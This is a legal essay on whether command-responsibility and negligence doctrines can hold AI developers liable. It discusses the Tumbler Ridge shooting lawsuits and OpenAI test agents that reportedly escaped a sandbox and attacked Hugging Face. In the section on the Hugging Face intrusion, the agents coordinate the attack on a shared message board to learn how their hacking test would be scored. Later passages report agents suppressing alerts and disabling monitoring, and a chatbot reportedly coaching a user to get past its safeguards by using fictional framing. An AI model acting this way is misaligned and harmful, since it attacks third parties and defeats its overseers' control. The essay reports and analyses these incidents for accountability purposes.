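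*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a middle course for military systems that help people choose targets. A court would presume that a commander who authorised a high-risk system, or failed to prevent its use, was reckless, unless the commander could show due diligence. This still requires fault, but it puts the burden of proof on the commander, who has better access to the evidence. The presumption would face a serious obstacle at the ICC because Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants against any reversal of the burden of proof. A civil statute for AI companies could adopt such a presumption more easily.

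### Convicting for negligence of a crime of intent

The appeals judges' discomfort with negligence reflects Damaška's objection about culpability, or personal blame. Other scholars press this objection hardest over genocide, which requires a special intent. William Schabas wrote that "it is impossible to commit a crime of intent by negligence". Kai Ambos called the combination a "stunning contradiction". Guénaël Mettraux thought the result excessive and plainly unfair. Robinson, who collects these criticisms, points out that most scholars in the field accept punishing gross negligence in itself, for example through a separate offence of dereliction, but object to tying it to the subordinates' crimes.

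Robinson first replies that failing to think can itself be blameworthy. A railway switch operator who plays cards and forgets about an incoming train shows indifference to the passengers, because the job required attention. He adds that an accomplice need not share the killer's state of mind, a principle the Rwanda tribunal accepted even for genocide.

That is correct, but it does not explain why a negligent commander can be liable without knowing about the crime when an ordinary accomplice must know about it. Robinson justifies the difference with the principle that people should not benefit from ignorance they have culpably created. He compares the commander to an airline pilot who must switch on a warning system and respond to its lights. It would be strange to punish a pilot who ignored a light but acquit one who chose never to turn the system on.

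The comparison is persuasive for a pilot who makes that choice, but less so for a commander who honestly believed that the reporting system worked or was simply bad at the job. Unlike someone who is wilfully blind, such a commander may not suspect anything. Robinson would answer that this commander is usually not grossly negligent and so would not be convicted. His defence of the rule therefore depends on courts insisting on gross negligence, and he acknowledges that the rule would be harder to justify otherwise.

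In their summary of the article *"Reason to Know" in the Law of Command Responsibility* (2022), Fellmeth and Crawford question the contrast between tolerating crimes and merely neglecting to supervise, arguing that subordinates can take a commander's inaction as permission. Their main example is the Brereton Report, an Australian inquiry into killings by special forces in Afghanistan. The inquiry found that Special Air Service commanders had heard Afghans' claims that soldiers were committing war crimes and had not investigated, because they were inclined to disbelieve complaints. It largely excused the commanders. Fellmeth and Crawford think the inquiry misapplied the law, since partial information like this can oblige a commander to inquire.

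They also answer Mettraux, arguing that if a commander were liable only after receiving verified proof and consciously choosing not to act, the law would excuse both total neglect of supervision and wilful blindness to warning signs. This is a strong point against Mettraux, though it supports a duty to follow up warnings more clearly than a duty to look for them.

The argument about silent permission depends on features of military life such as training in obedience, rigid hierarchy and closed units. It could apply to some extent inside an AI company, where staff may conclude from a manager's silence that nobody wants to hear about dangerous users. It hardly applies to users, who do not look to the company's managers for approval.

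### General and specific knowledge

An AI company usually has a great deal of general knowledge about how people misuse models, but much less specific knowledge about whether a particular user may do a particular kind of harm. The rulings that IRMCT collects show how specific the tribunals required knowledge to be.

The appeals judges were fairly strict about whose crimes the information had to concern. In the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, they distinguished information about the general situation in the country from information that put him on notice about his own subordinates. They were also strict about the type of crime. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in Bosnia where guards beat detainees. The judges held that knowing of beatings did not by itself give him reason to know of torture, which requires a prohibited purpose. He also had to have information, even if only general,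 that guards might be beating people for such a purpose.

The judges were less strict about how likely the crime had to be. Pavle Strugar commanded Yugoslav forces that shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik. His trial judges required a strong risk that his troops would shell it unlawfully. The appeals judges called this an error, because it was enough that he had information sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry.

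This combination has an odd result when applied to AI. A company with very many users may be practically certain that one of them will use its model to plan violence, without knowing who. That near-certainty would not meet the tribunals' standard, while a moderate suspicion about one identifiable person might. The distinction is defensible, because a suspicion about one person gives the company someone to investigate. But it makes "reason to know" a poor test for decisions that affect all users at once, such as whether to release a model.

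### What an AI company holds

The tribunals' tests do not apply directly to ordinary users, because users are not a developer's subordinates. But the tests show what a company's records would prove if a legislature adopted one of these tests without requiring hierarchy.

Suppose a structured test finds that a model can give substantial help with making a weapon. The company then has actual knowledge of the ability but only general knowledge of the danger, because the result identifies no user or plan. Under Bagilishema, that would not give the company reason to know of a later attack. It could satisfy ordinary negligence if a reasonable developer would have foreseen that someone would use the ability. It might also support a finding that the company "should have known" if the company then made no effort to see who was using the ability. Product liability has its own test of whether a risk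 was "known or knowable".

Test results would count for more if the model itself carried out the harm, because they would describe the tendencies of the actor, much like a report that a soldier is violent. For an open-weight model, they may be the best evidence there will ever be. The developer makes its decisive choice before anyone has downloaded the weights, when it can know only in general terms what users will do. A law that required specific knowledge would therefore almost never apply to a decision to release weights.

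A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. It adds little to what the company knows, but it makes that knowledge easy to prove. A company that has published a warning about its model's hacking ability cannot plausibly claim to have been unaware of that ability. The knowledge is still general, so a card meets the same legal tests as the results it reports. The defence could also use the card as evidence that the company looked for dangers and took precautions. Under the conscious disregard test, a prosecutor using the card against a particular executive would have to show that the executive had read it and that it clearly indicated crimes rather than the possibility of crimes.

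Reports of actual misuse are stronger evidence, because they show that people have already exploited the ability. A report that criminals have used the model for fraud gives the company only general knowledge. A report that identifies a group and its methods may give the company reason to know that the same group will try again. In the case of Enver Hadžihasanović, a Bosnian army commander, the appeals judges held that past offences by the same subordinates could be alarming enough to require an inquiry, depending on the circumstances, but they rejected any automatic inference from past crimes to future ones. A report about one group of fraudsters would give the company little reason to suspect an unrelated group, and no reason to suspect a user planning a shooting.

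A flagged account is usually the first specific evidence, because it points to one user. In the suit over the account that Google allegedly flagged 38 times, the number of flags makes it hard to argue that nothing called for a closer look. But whether the flags gave notice of a particular harm depends on what they were for. Under the reasoning in Krnojelac's case, flags for sexual content would not warn the company that a user might kill someone, but repeated flags for threats against named people could well give it reason to know of the danger, even if no employee had opened them.

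That last possibility shows why Robinson's worry about unread reports matters for AI companies. Automated filters can produce far more flags than staff can review, and many will be false alarms. If every flag counted as notice, a company could be liable for missing one serious warning among thousands of mistaken ones, even if it had organised its reviews sensibly. Under a negligence test, a court could consider whether the system for sorting flags was reasonable, but a conscious disregard test would not cover a flag that nobody had opened.

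A reviewer's recommendation is the strongest evidence of knowledge. Suppose an employee reads the conversations, concludes that the user may attack people and advises a manager to call the police. Both now have specific knowledge of the user and the kind of harm. Neither has actual knowledge that an attack will happen, but the recommendation easily satisfies "reason to know", and a manager who set it aside without considering it might have consciously disregarded clear information.

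The manager's best defence would be that they took the recommendation seriously. People write violent fiction, vent anger and describe fantasies they never act on, so the messages may not have "clearly indicated" a crime. A manager who read them carefully and judged the danger too remote may have been mistaken, but did not disregard them. A court would need to see the messages and the reasons the manager recorded at the time.

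If the chief executive never heard of the recommendation, the manager's knowledge does not become the chief executive's, though some legal systems let courts combine what employees know when the defendant is the company. If the chief executive had told staff never to pass on such warnings, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, but the difference between general and specific knowledge would matter again. The chief executive probably believed that some users were dangerous. Under Global-Tech, the prosecutor would have to show that the chief executive believed the particular fact the offence requires was highly probable. If that fact is this user's plan, the prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge of it from a policy of not asking about anyone.

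## When the developer's own AI agents do the harm

A customer is hard to describe as a developer's subordinate, but the developer's own AI agents fit that description better. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a task, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. When a company tests its own agents, it chooses the model, sets the task, supplies the computers and can end the run, and no user is involved in any damage the agents cause.

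In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing, and they broke into another company's systems. In November, California sued.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had found no tampering with the public models or datasets. The company has since said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

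OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of it to 19 July, three days after the victim went public. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

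According to California's complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They allegedly took some 17,600 hostile actions over roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. After six days' work at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack on the message board, which nobody at OpenAI had authorised. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score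 it. At least one agent stayed out. In written reasoning that readers quote in a discussion of the report on the LessWrong forum, it called the others' conduct malicious and concluded that it should avoid it.

### What OpenAI could have known in June

OpenAI's August report contains the most damaging evidence about what the company knew. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of this behaviour. In one run, agents increasingly looked for and exploited weaknesses in the systems around them.

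If the agents were soldiers, a record like this might oblige their commander to inquire under the Hadžihasanović ruling on past offences. Past conduct is arguably a better guide to future conduct for AI agents than for soldiers in the same unit, who differ much more from one another. Hundreds of agents may be copies of one model, so what some copies do is good evidence of what others will do under similar conditions.

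The timing of the information still matters, because investigators who search old logs in August can find a pattern that nobody had noticed in June. The result under the Čelebići test would depend on whether alarming information was available to OpenAI before the attack. Learning of the attack only after its victim had announced it suggests weak monitoring, which would matter more under the Blaškić trial judges' standard, with its duty to find out.

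The outside investigation does not settle the point. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, while the investigators' report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. Commenters on LessWrong also complained that OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a broader pattern. A court deciding what OpenAI should have known would want answers to both.

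### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The suit is civil, so nobody faces prison. It makes two main claims.

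One legal theory is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing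 other people's resources. The two verbs describe different degrees of fault, because staff who ignored a sign had actual knowledge of it, while staff who missed one had at most constructive knowledge. California can plead both because neither of its claims requires proof that a particular manager had a guilty mind.

The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to Xinhua's account of the filing, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That gap mainly supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public. It would help prove foreseeability only if enough of the 80 incidents happened before July and someone at OpenAI noticed them or should have. Some of the disclosures came later. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that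 in September the company revealed six more and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. Whether OpenAI had to publish every incident depends on incident-reporting laws.

Bonta has had trouble establishing the facts. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and the complaint says the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The complaint also says that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will handle severe risks. This may be one of California's better arguments, because a company that has written down the precaution it thinks necessary will struggle to convince a court that no reasonable developer would have taken it.

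California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 for 80 incidents, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, or $88 million for 17,600 hostile actions. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

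OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

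Other companies seem to have the same problem. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a separate suit that four nonprofits brought against five AI developers, cites a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. But this is an awkward defence against a charge of foreseeability, because if every major lab knew that agents under test could get out of control, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. The argument works better as evidence that OpenAI's precautions were no worse than its competitors', though the whole industry's precautions could still be inadequate.

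### The defence that the AI acted by itself

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that at the press conference Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines". A California statute, AB 316, already blocks the simplest form of that excuse. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

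AB 316 creates no new liability, so a victim of runaway agents would still have to show much the same thing as a victim of any other careless business. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face had sued, OpenAI could not have argued that the agents acted on their own, but it could have argued that no reasonable developer would have expected them to. It is also unclear how much the statute helps Bonta, since it concerns harm to the plaintiff and he is suing on behalf of the public.

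### AI systems as "digital subordinates"

Bonta treats the agents as dangerous equipment that their owner failed to secure, but some scholars of the law of war would treat AI systems as subordinates. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) begins with Lavender and Gospel, two AI systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to recommend targets. People make the final decision, but they tend to accept a machine's recommendations uncritically (automation bias). If such a system mistakes a shelter full of displaced families for a weapons store and an officer approves the strike, it may be hard to find anyone with the state of mind that a war crime requires.

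Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt command responsibility by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would be accountable for a system under his control even if it were highly autonomous. They would also count developers, procurement officers, operators and others in an extended chain of decision-makers as commanders. They further propose that people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely be liable as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They think these changes need no new treaty, and they prefer them to strict liability, which other writers have suggested.

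Their description of the technology makes the theory harder to apply to most developers. They argue that human control over these systems is often an illusion, and that people may be able to control them directly only at an early stage, such as design or testing. But a superior must have effective control at the time of the failure to act, and a company that delivered a targeting system two years earlier usually has no such control when an officer approves a strike.

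OpenAI was still running the agents that attacked Hugging Face when they did the damage, during testing, so this difficulty does not arise. They therefore fit the term "digital subordinate" better than the systems Scharf and Bazzy coined it for. However, the intrusion was not an international crime, so the theory could apply only by analogy.

### Why a machine makes a poor subordinate

Guido Acquaviva, whose 2023 article Scharf and Bazzy cite, pointed out that Article 28 of the Rome Statute centres on human beings. That makes it hard to hold a superior criminally liable for what an autonomous weapon does, and may leave nobody responsible.

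*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) develops this objection in two parts, the first of which concerns control. Buchan and Tsagourias regard autonomous cyber weapons as subordinates, and had argued that commanders can withdraw or replace them and limit where and when they operate. Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, including missiles, which nobody calls subordinates. The signs of effective control that the ICC listed in Bemba's case include powers to promote and discipline, which make sense only for people. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and can deter them with punishment. Spadaro concludes that it is inaccurate to call someone who develops, programs or operates an autonomous weapon its superior.

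This part of the objection is a little weaker now. Spadaro was writing about weapons, whereas the agents OpenAI was testing could discuss a plan among themselves, divide up the work and, in at least one case, decline to join in. Whatever was happening inside that agent, its developer can use training to make such refusals more or less common, which looks more like a commander's influence over soldiers than like aiming a missile.

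Spadaro's second point is harder to answer. Command responsibility requires a subordinate whose conduct meets every element of a crime, including the mental element, and whom a court could punish. Spadaro argues that a machine cannot have the required state of mind. Even a court willing to call it a subordinate would therefore find no crime for which its superior could be liable. Attributing the crime to the human operator instead raises similar problems, because the operator may not have intended or known what the weapon would do.

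Courts could meet this objection by deciding that an AI agent can have intent. The Hugging Face agents left written reasoning about what they were doing and why, which is more than prosecutors have for many human defendants. But it would be strange to change the law so much just to hold a company responsible when it built the agents and was running them at the time. The change might even help the company, because its lawyers could present the agent as the main culprit.

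### Treating the agents' conduct as the company's own

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes a simpler approach in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). The law would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefit from it. The company would then be liable, in civil or criminal law, for harm the algorithm causes, as if a human employee had caused it.

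OpenAI would probably satisfy both conditions, since it ran the agents on its own systems and was using the tests to develop its models. A court would still have to decide whether the attack fell within the scope of the agents' work. Suppose an employer sends a trainee to take a professional exam, and the trainee burgles the examiner's office to find out how the exam will be marked. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the employer should be liable. They would be less sympathetic to the employer if it had rewarded the trainee for smaller break-ins, and OpenAI's training may have done roughly that.

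Diamantis's proposal also differs from command responsibility in how it treats careful supervision. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work even if it supervised them carefully, while a commander who took all reasonable steps is not liable. If courts treated agents as employees, a victim would not need to prove what the developer knew or should have known. This rule suits claims for compensation, because the company that runs the agents can insure against the loss or reduce the risk, but it is less suited to criminal punishment.

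Crimes that require intent would remain a problem. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as intending the decisions its automated systems make. This would solve the problem, but it would attribute to OpenAI an intention that perhaps no one there had.

### How much of the analogy survives

Effective control is the element of command responsibility that applies best here, although the phrase "loss of control" seems to suggest otherwise. It means the ability to intervene, which a commander may still have when troops disobey. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nobody had effective control over agents that had escaped and were ignoring their instructions. But OpenAI could have ended the test if it had been watching, and California alleges that it removed safeguards itself and then failed to monitor what happened.

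This reasoning may not hold for every future case. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A company whose agents can do that may have no real chance to intervene once they start. Its responsibility would then have to rest on its earlier decision to run them.

The knowledge element survives too, since a developer can test its own agents repeatedly and read the records before giving them more freedom.

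For a machine, the useful equivalent of punishment is correction, which means finding out why the model behaved as it did and changing its training. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, much as an army does with a faulty weapon. A company cannot correct a model if it only locks it away.

When a company's AI agents cause harm, no subordinate has committed a crime, so much of the reason for command responsibility disappears. The doctrine exists because soldiers make their own criminal choices and the law needs a special rule to hold their commander responsible. The company's decisions to train the model in a certain way, weaken its safeguards and start the test are its own acts, and a court can judge them directly. OpenAI's August findings strengthen this point, since a company that reinforced the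 dangerous behaviour did more than fail to prevent it.

A legislature could still borrow the rule by making it an offence to fail to prevent an AI agent from doing what would be a crime if a person did it. However, many crimes depend on intent. Accessing a computer, for example, may be a crime only if the intruder knows the access is forbidden, so prosecutors would again have to argue about what the agent knew. Defining the offence by the damage and the company's own fault, without reference to the agent's state of mind, would be more workable.

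## Negligence, and whether a developer owes a duty to its users' victims

Negligence law lets an injured person sue a company without proving that anyone there commanded the attacker or wanted the attack. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them, and that it breached this duty by being less careful than a reasonable person in its position. The claimant must also show that the breach caused the injury and that the injury is a type of damage that the law compensates.

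"Should have known" matters mostly when a court considers breach. A driver who speeds past a school at the end of the school day is careless even if she never thought of children, because a reasonable driver would have.

Duty is usually easy to establish in a negligence case. Drivers, for example, owe an undisputed duty to other people on the road. Duty is harder to establish when the complaint is that the defendant failed to stop somebody else. The common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and most of Canada, does not usually require anyone to control a stranger or to warn the people the stranger may hurt. If someone in a bar overhears a man planning to shoot his neighbour and does nothing, the neighbour's family cannot sue them for failing to make a phone call, even though making one would have been easy.

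Command responsibility does not create a duty from knowledge and ability alone either, as the police officer example in Halilović's case showed. Negligence has exceptions, though, and the Tumbler Ridge litigation depends heavily on whether one of them covers OpenAI. Duty is a question of law, so a judge can decide it before trial, and a company that wins on duty does not have to persuade a jury that it was careful.

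### The flagged account and the shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one of the lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Employees discussed whether to call the police, but the company decided against it and banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

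On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were hurt. One of them, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, has a catastrophic brain injury, according to a lawsuit filed on her behalf.

The families allege that they learned of the banned account only because OpenAI employees leaked the story to the Wall Street Journal. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Newsday reports. In the letter Altman confirmed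 that the company banned the account in June and told nobody in law enforcement, but he did not concede that OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police.

Gebala's family sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March. According to Fortune (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event. Seven more suits followed in April in the federal court in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The plaintiffs in those suits accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, of supplying a defective product and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

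On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

British Columbia itself sued in the same court on 21 September. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the province wants compensation for its emergency response and the town's recovery. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it detects and handles conversations about violence. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that it chose California because that is where OpenAI made the decision not to report (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

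### What happened inside OpenAI

Both sides accept that OpenAI flagged the account, reviewed it, banned it and did not call the police, but they disagree about how the company reached that decision. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders refused. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral.

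The September suits also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school, alleges in her complaint that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. She alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but cannot yet prove. The suits do not name Lehane as a defendant.

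Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

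Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Gebala's suit treats the ban as further evidence of negligence, describing it as a one-off deactivation that a user could easily get round by following OpenAI's own published guidance.

Mother Jones has reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get past its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The chatbot also reportedly called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later suggested improvements.

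On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, including of tactical advice about weapons and explosives, and ordered the release of the rest on 8 December. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and much of the material was already public. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, an American law restricting disclosure of users' electronic communications, applied to ChatGPT.

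### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI first argued that the suits belonged in British Columbia's courts, not American ones. In dozens of motions filed in September, it said this was because the shooting involved the province's police, mental health services, gun laws and schools. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the witnesses and records are there too.

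Canadian law may be no more favorable to the company. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a young woman whom a drunk guest had injured in a car crash. But the Court distinguished the hosts from bars, which do owe such a duty. A bar can monitor how much its customers drink, and it makes money from serving them. A company that monitors its users' conversations and charges for its service has more in common with a bar than with the hosts of a private party.

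OpenAI also argues that it owed the victims no duty. The unredacted version of this motion became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. In it, OpenAI says that the law did not require it to report the conversations, and denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens a specific person. The question of duty was still open when the motion became public.

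In the motion, OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another company's AI and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent.

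These figures are good evidence that the safeguards had some effect, which helps OpenAI on breach. They help less on knowledge, because 1,800 refusals mean that the system repeatedly identified a problem with one person's requests, and a jury might wonder why that did not lead to another human review. Much depends on how many of the refusals came from the second account, after the company had judged its owner dangerous enough to ban.

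### The therapist's duty to protect others

California's Supreme Court created the best-known exception to the general rule in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, decided he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

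The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to people the patient may attack. Therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The duty therefore extends to constructive knowledge, although therapists do not command their patients. But the court held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty to warn, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar, even though they had known of the threat and had held Poddar in custody.

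OpenAI wants to be treated like the police, while the plaintiffs want it treated like the psychologist. The British Columbia claim alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter "pseudo-therapy" and that OpenAI took on a duty to report by knowingly permitting this, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT*. Barrie 360 reports that the claim also says the duty arose because ChatGPT "fostered" a close relationship with her. Corley's order gives some support to the comparison with the psychologist, since it describes a user who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health and calls ChatGPT's responses to her a central issue.

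The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist is weak for ordinary conversations, even though a chatbot can receive the same confidences. A therapist has a limited number of patients, is trained to assess them and can start the process of committing one to hospital. OpenAI has more than a billion users, and no one there reads most of what they write. The comparison is much better for what allegedly happened in June 2025, when trained staff read one user's messages and formed an opinion about how dangerous she was. A court could impose a duty once staff have formed such an opinion, without extending it to every ChatGPT conversation.

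The plaintiffs may have more trouble with the requirement of an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a five-year-old within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened a particular person or an identifiable group. The state later passed a law under which therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

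If Van Rootselaar never mentioned her school or her family as targets, a human therapist in California might not have owed her victims a duty either. The investigators allegedly referred to "real people", which suggests that they thought the danger was more than fantasy but doesn't show whether they could tell whom she meant.

OpenAI is making a similar defence in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known, because its staff had read the messages.

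### Supplying a dangerous person

Under the rule of negligent entrustment, a supplier can be liable to whoever gets hurt if it gives a dangerous thing to someone it knows, or should know, is unfit to have it. The usual example is lending a car to someone who is drunk. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court applied the rule to a shop that had sold a rifle to an intoxicated man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The shop had no special relationship with either of them. The rule would also apply to a rental firm that handed a truck to an obviously suspicious customer.

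OpenAI had no reason to treat Van Rootselaar as unfit before her first account was flagged, and afterwards it banned her. An entrustment claim would therefore have to concern the second account. The plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI should have recognised her, and that a reasonable company would have made it harder for a banned user to come back. It is plausible to demand this after a ban for planning gun violence, but doing so would push companies towards checking the identity of all their users. Courts have mostly applied the entrustment rule to physical objects, and might not extend it to a service that runs on the supplier's own computers.

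### Starting to protect people and doing it badly

A passer-by has no duty to rescue a drowning swimmer, but he may be liable if he starts a rescue and carelessly abandons it, because other people on the beach may have stopped looking for help. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends this idea to services that protect third parties. A person who takes on such a service must perform it with reasonable care if doing it badly would increase the danger, if someone relies on it, or if the person is taking over a protective duty that someone else already owed.

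OpenAI had taken on a protective task of this general kind by building filters to find dangerous users, hiring investigators to assess them and setting a threshold for telling the police. British Columbia alleges in its complaint that the company "stayed silent and assumed the risk" of what followed. In American tort law, assumption of risk normally describes a claimant who accepted a danger, so the phrase is more rhetorical than technical here. The closest legal theory is probably voluntary undertaking.

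Reliance is the main difficulty. OpenAI published a blog post saying that it notifies police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the post appeared in April 2026, after the shooting, so nobody could have relied on it beforehand. The province also points to OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT was safe and protected the public, but a teacher in Tumbler Ridge is unlikely to have taken fewer precautions because OpenAI reviewed its users' chats.

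It is also hard to argue that the review made the danger worse. The plaintiffs could say that the ban drove Van Rootselaar to an account that the investigators were not watching, but if OpenAI had never reviewed anyone, she would have kept the first account. Although this exception fits the company's conduct quite well, the victims would have difficulty using it.

### Whether OpenAI was a bystander at all

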